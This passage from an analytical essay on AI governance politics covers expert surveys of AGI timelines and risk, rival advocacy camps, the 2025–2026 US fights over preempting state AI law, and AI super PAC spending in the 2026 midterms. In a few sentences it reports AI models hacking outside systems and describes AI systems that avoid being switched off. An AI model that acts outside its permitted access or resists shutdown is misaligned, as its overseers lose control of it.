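Members of a profession usually don't share the same values. Economists share methods and some causal beliefs but want different things, whereas a school such as the Keynesians might form an epistemic community. Interest groups have shared values but need not agree about causes. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would not do.

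These experts matter most when officials don't know what their own country's interests are. The experts shape what officials want by explaining the problem to them, and their influence can last if they then take posts in ministries and international bodies. A crisis often starts the process, because officials may not notice how little they understand until something goes wrong.

John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, in the same collection, however, found that experts could agree only on questions outside the political fight. By 2026, AI was no longer one of those questions. Haas also studied whether experts had influence, not whether they were right, and experts can agree and still be wrong.

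Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating nuclear arms control. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders relied on the community's theories and models. This weakens the possible objection that nobody can be an expert on a catastrophe that has never happened.

AI researchers as a whole look more like a profession than what Haas calls an epistemic community. The people who work on catastrophic risk come closer to his definition, since most of them want to prevent human extinction, think advanced AI will be hard to control, and favour policies to slow or test it. But they lack a standard of evidence that other AI researchers accept. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one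 that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

In Field's survey, 78 per cent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may never have studied them because they found the subject implausible.

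### When experts expect human-level AI

The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Because the same people answer each time, changes in the results are more likely to reflect changes in their views.

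The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

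The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of it happening after 2065. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). The wide range of dates reflects how unsure the typical expert was, not how much experts disagreed with one another.

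Experts may have been too slow to adjust their forecasts. The survey also asked them to predict the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

Before this panel existed, the median date in surveys of AI researchers had already moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The panel consisted of different people and used a different definition, so its date of 2050 does not mean that experts have since become more cautious.

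### How likely they think a disaster is

Estimates of the danger vary so much partly because researchers ask about different disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from May and June 2026, covers both a fairly modest harm and the death of a tenth of humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI risk specialists about 24 dangers between September and November 2025. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about human extinction.

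| Survey | Outcome | By when | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% (median) |
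| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years, after slow AI progress to 2030 | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 2100 | 10% (median) |

The choice of experts matters too. Multiplying the median panellist's 62 per cent by that group's one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031 gives about 15 per cent by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' specialists gave a higher figure for a single category of risk, even though their question set a much higher threshold for deaths and an earlier deadline. They rated only risks within their own expertise, and people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it. About 20 per cent of the specialists invited directly or through colleagues took part, while others volunteered through a public form.

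An average can also hide wide disagreement. In 2023 the median answer to the extinction question was 5 per cent but the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high numbers. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed on the middle of the range of harm but disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

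The 2023 survey had a 15 per cent response rate, and critics have attacked it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many questions were written from an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such AI gave the same median of 5 per cent. That is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to respond, but it doesn't show that researchers who have hardly thought about a question can estimate the answer reliably.

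A larger survey seems to contradict this one. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from a summer 2024 survey of people who had published AI papers. Asked for their biggest worry, only 3 per cent chose existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who opened the survey, but the analysed responses came from about 4 per cent of the people invited.

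Both results can be true, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction decades from now may still worry most about fake videos in the next election. The 3 per cent figure measures how many researchers put extinction first, not how many consider it a serious possibility.

### What they think governments should do

Experts agree more about who should act. The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study rated general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly every risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a Pew Research Center survey in which both the public and the 1,013 AI experts wanted more regulation, although the experts were more optimistic about the technology.

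In the June 2026 survey results, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released them.

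Researchers have surveyed politicians much less often. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became popular. Most officials supported government oversight, and support grew among Republicans between the two years. Many also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and Haas expected officials in that position to turn to experts. But local officials don't negotiate treaties or license frontier models, and their latest answers are now three years old.

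### Four camps

Public arguments about AI are more polarised than the surveys. Most of the prominent voices belong to one of four camps, which make different claims:

- People worried about catastrophic risk think developers may soon build systems that nobody can control, and that competition makes companies careless.
- People worried about present harms point to discrimination, surveillance, false information and badly paid data workers. Many think talk of extinction distracts regulators and makes companies' products seem more powerful than they are.
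- Accelerationists think the benefits of AI are so large that delay is the greater danger, and that regulation protects big companies or hands the lead to China.
- Sceptics of rapid progress think today's methods will not soon match human abilities, or that society will adopt AI slowly even if they do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it a "normal technology".

Many academic researchers are sceptical. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the 2026 models, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

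Which camps agree depends on the question. Accelerationists and people worried about catastrophe both expect very powerful AI, while the other two camps doubt that it is close. The two camps that worry about harm often agree on whether to regulate companies now.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a feud at the time between two stereotyped camps, which it calls "Ethics" (concerned with present harms) and "Alignment" (concerned with catastrophic risk). Ethics resented Alignment's money and access to governments, while Alignment felt that Ethics answered its arguments with mockery. Their main factual disagreement was over how likely AI agents were to escape control, which Ethics thought had a negligible chance of happening in the foreseeable future. But both camps distrusted technology companies and blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability for the harms they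 feared.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divided the people debating AI into "doomsayers", who worried about extinction; "reformers", who worried about present harms; and "warriors", who spoke of national security and competition with China, sometimes out of conviction and sometimes for money. Schneier and Sanders openly sympathised with the reformers, and the unflattering name "doomsayers" reflects that.

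Since then, OpenAI's models have hacked outside systems, so loss of control over an AI agent is no longer purely hypothetical, although these incidents were far from a threat to humanity. Schneier and Sanders described Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg as pushing for regulation that would burden smaller rivals. By 2025, both men's companies were asking the federal government to override state AI laws, and accelerationists, whom Schneier and Sanders had not treated as a separate faction, had gained posts in the White House.

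### Three statements and their signers

Members of the different camps keep signing the same statements, which is surprising if the camps are so divided. The best-known statement was published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes its single sentence, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

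The sentence included no remedy, and the signers soon favoured different ones. When California considered SB 1047 the next year, Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Altman's OpenAI and Google, which owns Hassabis's DeepMind, opposed it.

Different estimates of the danger don't fully explain this disagreement. Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, yet they disagree about what to do. Bengio has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while Amodei runs a frontier AI company and considers a halt undesirable.

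Bengio called for a ban by signing a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Because this was a specific policy, signing it was a bigger commitment than signing the one-sentence statement of 2023. None of the chief executives who signed in 2023 signed this one.

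Its supporters included Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama. Hinton fears that humans will lose control of AI. Many of Bannon's fellow populists are more worried about jobs or have religious objections. These reasons lead to the same demand for now. If scientists showed that superintelligence could be controlled, Hinton's main objection would weaken, but religious objections would not.

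On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers were an even more unusual mix, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

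Someone who fears catastrophe can sign such a statement to make Anthropic stop racing to build more advanced AI, while an accelerationist can sign it to make Anthropic stop issuing warnings, or to discredit a company that lobbies for regulation. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, both signed, but they probably couldn't agree on a safety policy for Anthropic to follow.

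A statement like this can still damage a company's reputation, because investors and officials notice when opponents agree. But an official who wanted to act on it would have to ask the signers what a safe AI company would do, and they would give contradictory answers.

### Does disagreement delay policy, or excuse delay?

Haas noticed that officials may use expert information to justify a policy of "wait and watch", which leaves the responsibility to their successors. Companies can do the same, as DuPont did when it kept questioning the case for deep cuts in CFCs even after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. So incomplete agreement didn't prevent action on ozone, although it gave opponents an argument.

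Whether disagreement among experts is a good reason to wait depends on what a policy costs. Suppose an AI disaster has a probability *p* and would cost $10 trillion, and a programme of compulsory audits would cost $10 billion and halve that probability. The audits would prevent an expected loss of $5 trillion × *p*, so they are worth the money if *p* is above 0.2 per cent. An expert who puts the risk at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent should both support them. Now suppose a long pause would also halve the probability but cost $1 trillion. It is worth the money only if *p* is above 20 per cent, so only the second expert should support it.

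Disagreement about the risk of catastrophe is therefore a much better reason to hesitate over a pause than over audits. Someone could still oppose audits because they doubt that audits work or expect them to entrench large companies, but more agreement about the size of the risk would not settle those objections.

Officials who cite expert disagreement as a reason to delay regulation assume that development should continue in the meantime. The October 2025 statement would forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so expert disagreement would delay the companies instead.

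## What did the American fights over AI law and the 2026 elections show?

American politicians have spent two years arguing about whether states should regulate AI before Congress does. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so several states have written their own. Supporters of preemption, which would override those laws, think the states should wait for Congress. Opponents want to keep the state laws until Congress replaces them.

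### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known it contained the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

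Several of the largest AI companies and the main business associations wanted preemption. The opposition was more mixed and included Democrats, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, family groups, Steve Bannon and Dario Amodei. They had different reasons but only had to agree on removing one clause. The governors were defending their states' powers, the family groups wanted to keep laws that protect children, and Amodei wanted a federal standard to come first.

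In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so it would qualify for a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected partly because her state had a law against unauthorised AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions, but she soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

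The vote shows that preemption had failed that week, but the 99 votes to remove the ban exaggerate how united senators were against it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban's supporters probably lacked a majority, and they had little reason to go on record for a clause that was about to lose.

### From Congress to the courts

Supporters tried again within months. Trahan (2026) recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the White House tried to put the same ban into a defence bill. When that failed too, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI protections. Lori Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and a party to the dispute, but the order of events is not in doubt.

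The coalitions had barely changed. The White House, Republican leaders in the House and the technology investors were on one side, and Democrats and Republican populists were on the other. Defence bills pass almost every year, which makes it attractive to attach a clause that could not pass alone. But they need votes from both parties, so a clause that splits Republicans and offends Democrats can endanger the whole bill.

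In the December 2025 executive order that set up the Justice Department's task force, Trump also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He promised that the administration's proposed federal law would leave state child-safety laws alone, a concession to the family groups that had helped defeat the ban in July.

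A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The administration has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress had passed no general AI law. Trump avoided his party's divisions by acting without Congress, but an executive order is much weaker than a federal law.

States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed what Trahan calls the first American law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. She argues that the 2025 ban would have erased such laws, and that California's law has not driven the leading companies away. They have stayed so far, but less than a year under a mild law is weak evidence about whether a strict one would drive them out.

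### The FRONTIER Act

In the summer of 2026, Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the 2025 ban. Their bill combined safety and transparency requirements for the largest developers with some preemption of state law. Meanwhile, Blackburn was working on the single federal rulebook that Trump had asked her for. Two Republicans who had been on opposite sides in 2025 were both offering federal rules along with limits on the states.

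Trahan now thinks the FRONTIER Act was modest and is revising it. In the new version, independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies. Developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could order them to fix a problem or pause a model.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the next Congress begins in January 2027. Until then, states may keep enforcing their laws unless a court stops them. Opponents of preemption have therefore kept the status quo they wanted, while people who want national limits on AI still have none.

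### Four groups and their donors

While Congress was deadlocked, people with opposite views on AI law were spending money to choose its next members. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes the four main groups:

| Group | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws |
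| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm); Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier AI companies, with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and two unions of teachers and professors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates who take it |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors; its leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | Making Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies |

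Each of the two larger networks runs a separate super PAC for each party. Leading the Future uses Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. This lets the same donors support candidates with opposing politics. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big ad in Utah praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while an ad in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

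Neither slogan is about AI. Voters who responded to these ads were not giving an opinion on AI policy, so the candidates' results aren't evidence of what voters think about it.

The networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future funded a super PAC supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to preemption, which Leading the Future wants.

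### How much they spent

Published totals differ mostly because they count different things. Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign (their "independent expenditures"). Gage cites $72.3 million for AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, from a tracker that adds up these reports. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a different tracker, run by the writer Molly White.

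Two other totals can't be compared with these. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports just over $29 million, but this covers only the groups that promote AI. The $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending.

Most of the money went to primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates:

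| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Public First, primaries (Sledge) | $50.7 million |
| Leading the Future, general election, to 26 October (Sataua) | $7.4 million |
| All AI-focused super PACs, both stages, to 6 November (Gage) | $72.3 million |

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

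Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for groups that wanted light regulation, according to Gage's figures. In news reports, "AI industry money" often refers only to the $27.9 million, although employees of AI companies helped to pay for the stricter side's spending too.

Reporters who checked single races against FEC filings usually found small differences. Sataua found $274,485 from Defending Our Values for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, compared with $262,625 in the OpenSecrets database. The total is less certain for the largest race, where Gage gives $3.2 million from FEC records for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, but $4.8 million from press reports. All these figures are early, because the groups' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

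FEC records leave out a good deal. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public reported that Leading the Future had raised just over $75 million. Even if the lower figure is right, the $27.9 million spent on candidates and the roughly $20 million the network still had leave more than $25 million unaccounted for. Some of it presumably paid for staff, state races and general advertising.

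The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If a super PAC pays a company that then pays others, the public may see only the first payment.

Public First's money is hard to trace too. In one quarter its nonprofit arm gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that supported Alex Bores in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections, but a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

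### The Bores race

Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary that year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

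Estimates of the AI groups' share vary here as well. Fortune (2026) reported $27 million from the two camps, compared with Sledge's $21.3 million, probably because Fortune included their allies. By either estimate, at least $13 million came from people outside the AI dispute.

Leading the Future was trying to make an example of Bores. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry super PACs as aiming to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. $8.1 million would be a small price for convincing legislators elsewhere that an AI bill could end their careers.

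But the group helped elect someone who may be worse for its donors. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article on the website of Encode, an AI advocacy group. On election night Lasher told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

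The result is poor evidence of how spending affects elections. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so money alone did not decide the race. Lasher had other advantages, including having worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. The attacks may still have reduced Bores's vote, and he might have lost by more without Public First. Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, which a group trying to discourage AI bills would not want.

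### Results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Darline Graham, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most to support, lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, another group that favours AI development, spent nearly $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

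Several sources report that Leading the Future lost every competitive race, but they disagree on how many there were. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Gage adds House races in Montana and North Carolina. White's tracker, *Election results*, uses a stricter rule and counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean".

None of these accounts treats Florida's 25th district as one of the network's competitive races, though Sataua includes it among the closest. Leading the Future backed the Democrat there, Jared Moskowitz, who won by 5.1 percentage points. The Republican it backed in Montana lost by 5.8 points in the count at the time. If races with narrow results count as competitive, the network won one of four such races.

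Party explains the results much better than AI money does. The table covers the races that Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats:

| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's candidates | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First's candidates | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Public First backed candidates from both parties in support of stronger safeguards. The Democrats it backed won, but all the Republicans lost except Ricketts, who was running against an independent. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent over three times as much on the losing Republican as Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz.

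Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of Public First's winners. But his San Francisco district is among the most Democratic in the country, so his victory does not show that supporting AI regulation wins elections in closely divided places.

### Why win rates mislead

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together appear to have the best record, because all eleven of their general-election targets lost. That total counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups targeted him. But nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

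If each of the nine had an 80 per cent chance of losing without any help from these groups, and the races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be about 13 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because in a wave many candidates of one party lose for the same reasons. The wave against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, because he was a Democrat, but a single race is weak evidence.

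Groups can also improve their record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same favourites and chose its candidates in the other 18 races by tossing a coin would win about 90 per cent on average.

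The AI networks had similar records in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won and only one had lost, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. Of the candidates Public First had supported in 11 races, only Bores had lost. Most of the money went to uncertain primaries, but most of the victories may have come in safer ones, since a group can add a safe candidate to its record for very little money.

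### Did the industry's money fail, or keep candidates quiet?

Some evidence supports the view that the industry wasted its money. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future lost nearly all its close races, and Graham's opponent used the network's support for her as an insult.

Still, the general election was a weak test. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates who were going to win anyway. Spending on such candidates can't change who sits in Congress, but it may help a group get meetings with members later. Nobody can judge in November 2026 whether the spending has worked, because the new members have not yet voted.

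The separate claim that money kept candidates quiet is about deterrence. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, even if the super PAC spends nothing in that legislator's district. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, and it can frighten legislators without spending that money on advertising. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from such fear. Hashim expects members to fear the AI industry's super PACs less after November, which implies that they feared them before.

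Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a finding that Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. But a candidate can attack data centres, which most voters dislike, without mentioning tests for frontier models or making developers pay for harm. Candidates who didn't mention those subjects may simply have thought voters cared more about electricity bills.

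Both claims could be true. The industry may have discouraged some legislators from proposing rules while failing to defeat the politicians who attacked it on a more popular issue. To find out, researchers would need to know which bills legislators considered and then dropped. If fear of the industry was the main obstacle, more legislators would probably sponsor strict AI bills in 2027, now that the industry's favoured candidates have lost.

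### Data centres on the ballot

Voters gave a clearer answer about data centres than about AI regulation. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. All but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. The measures ranged from a permanent ban in Edgewater, Florida, to limits in Perry, Ohio, on companies that wanted tax breaks.

Other counts are slightly lower but support the same conclusion. Merchant quotes a report of more than 30 localities in nine states, and Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) gives at least 38 jurisdictions. Some of these counts came before all the results were in, and a locality can vote on more than one measure.

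In this fight, left-wing critics of AI companies and Trump's populist supporters wanted the same thing. They could act together without agreeing on national policy because each vote was about whether to allow data centres nearby. But the places that voted were not a random sample. Some were responding to projects already under way, and a town where nobody objected to a data centre would have had no reason to hold a vote.

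The measures could still slow AI development. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of planned American data centre growth. But companies can build in other states or countries, as the technology journalist Casey Newton points out in a column summarised by Newsroom America. Local bans give AI companies a reason to seek a deal with Congress, but they don't make models safer.

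It is also hard to tell how much AI affected the elections for Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests. These views are compatible, since a voter already angry about prices and corruption could also dislike data centres without changing their vote.

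### The new majority's divisions

The Democrats who take over Congress in January agree that AI needs rules, but not on which ones. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several camps:

- Progressives, with Senator Bernie Sanders as their leading voice, want moratoriums, protection for workers and taxes to pay for it.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions, such as making data centre companies share benefits with local communities.
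- Incrementalists would start with popular measures, such as national disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children.
- Members close to AI safety groups want independent audits of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports.

Many new members have no settled position. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

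These camps could combine their demands in one bill, because an audit requirement is compatible with a tax or a disclosure rule. But a larger bill gives more legislators a reason to vote against it. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 House members. With 261, House leaders could lose 43 Democrats and still have the 218 votes they need. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to end debate, plus one more for every Democrat who refused.

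To prepare for this problem, Public First had announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered friendly to AI safety. But most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost. It may therefore have fewer Republican allies just when supporters of regulation need them, though Ricketts will still be in the Senate.

Hashim nonetheless expected Congress to pass, in the first months of 2027, a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, one that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models and preempt fewer state laws. Newton was more cautious, noting that after 2016 Congress argued about social media for years without passing meaningful regulation.

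President Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Even with Hashim's highest numbers and every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. A bill that Trump is willing to sign could pass with far fewer Republicans, but he would get a say in its contents.

Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the defeat could make him doubt the advisers who favoured the industry, and because AI companies will probably soften their opposition. Trump has also asked for a single federal rulebook more than once, so the easiest bill for him to sign may be one that overrides state laws, which many Democrats have spent two years defending.

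## Should advocates persuade insiders or mobilise the public?

A few legislators and their staff will draft any AI bill Congress considers in 2027, and voters will decide whether those legislators keep their seats. AI safety advocates can try to influence either group. An inside strategy relies on private access to decision-makers, such as through briefings, advisory posts or jobs at AI companies, while an outside strategy relies on public pressure, protest and elections.

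Persuading insiders works best if a few people can commit their institution, because advocates then need to convince only those people. Public pressure works best if officials compete for support and fear losing it. They have less to fear if every party ignores an issue, because voters who care about it then have nobody better to vote for.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it could not make the company accept the decision. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, counts this among the AI safety movement's failures, although the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it.

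### Quiet politics

In *Quiet politics and business power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives the best-known account of when private access beats public opinion. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely follows takeover rules. Political parties therefore left the subject alone, and organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. The managers relied more on skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to their expertise than on campaign donations.

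In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper sums up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". A toy example shows why. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters and 70 per cent of them want stricter AI rules, but only 1 in 100 of those supporters would change their vote over the issue. A legislator who opposes the rules loses 2,100 votes. If 1 in 20 of the rules' opponents would change their vote, a legislator who supports the rules loses 4,500, so the minority gets its way. If the share of supporters who would change their vote rises to 3 in 100, a legislator who opposes the rules loses 6,300 votes, and the majority wins even though nobody's opinion of the rules has changed.

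*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes Swiss votes on immigration and executive pay that business lost even though it was united. But business can still win when an issue gets a lot of public attention. Swiss business associations defeated an inheritance tax by persuading the press and the public that it would ruin small firms.

Public attention can also divide business. After the financial crisis, once large British banks realised that the government would impose harsh reforms, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for terms that suited its own structure. Advocates who face a united industry may therefore be able to split it by making regulation look inevitable.

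People can also work to change how salient an issue is. FAOS (2021), a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, summarises studies showing that businesses use various strategies to keep issues out of public attention. Danish unions have also benefited from using quiet politics. AI safety advocates can do the same, as long as what they want would not burden anyone much.

### How much does the public care about AI?

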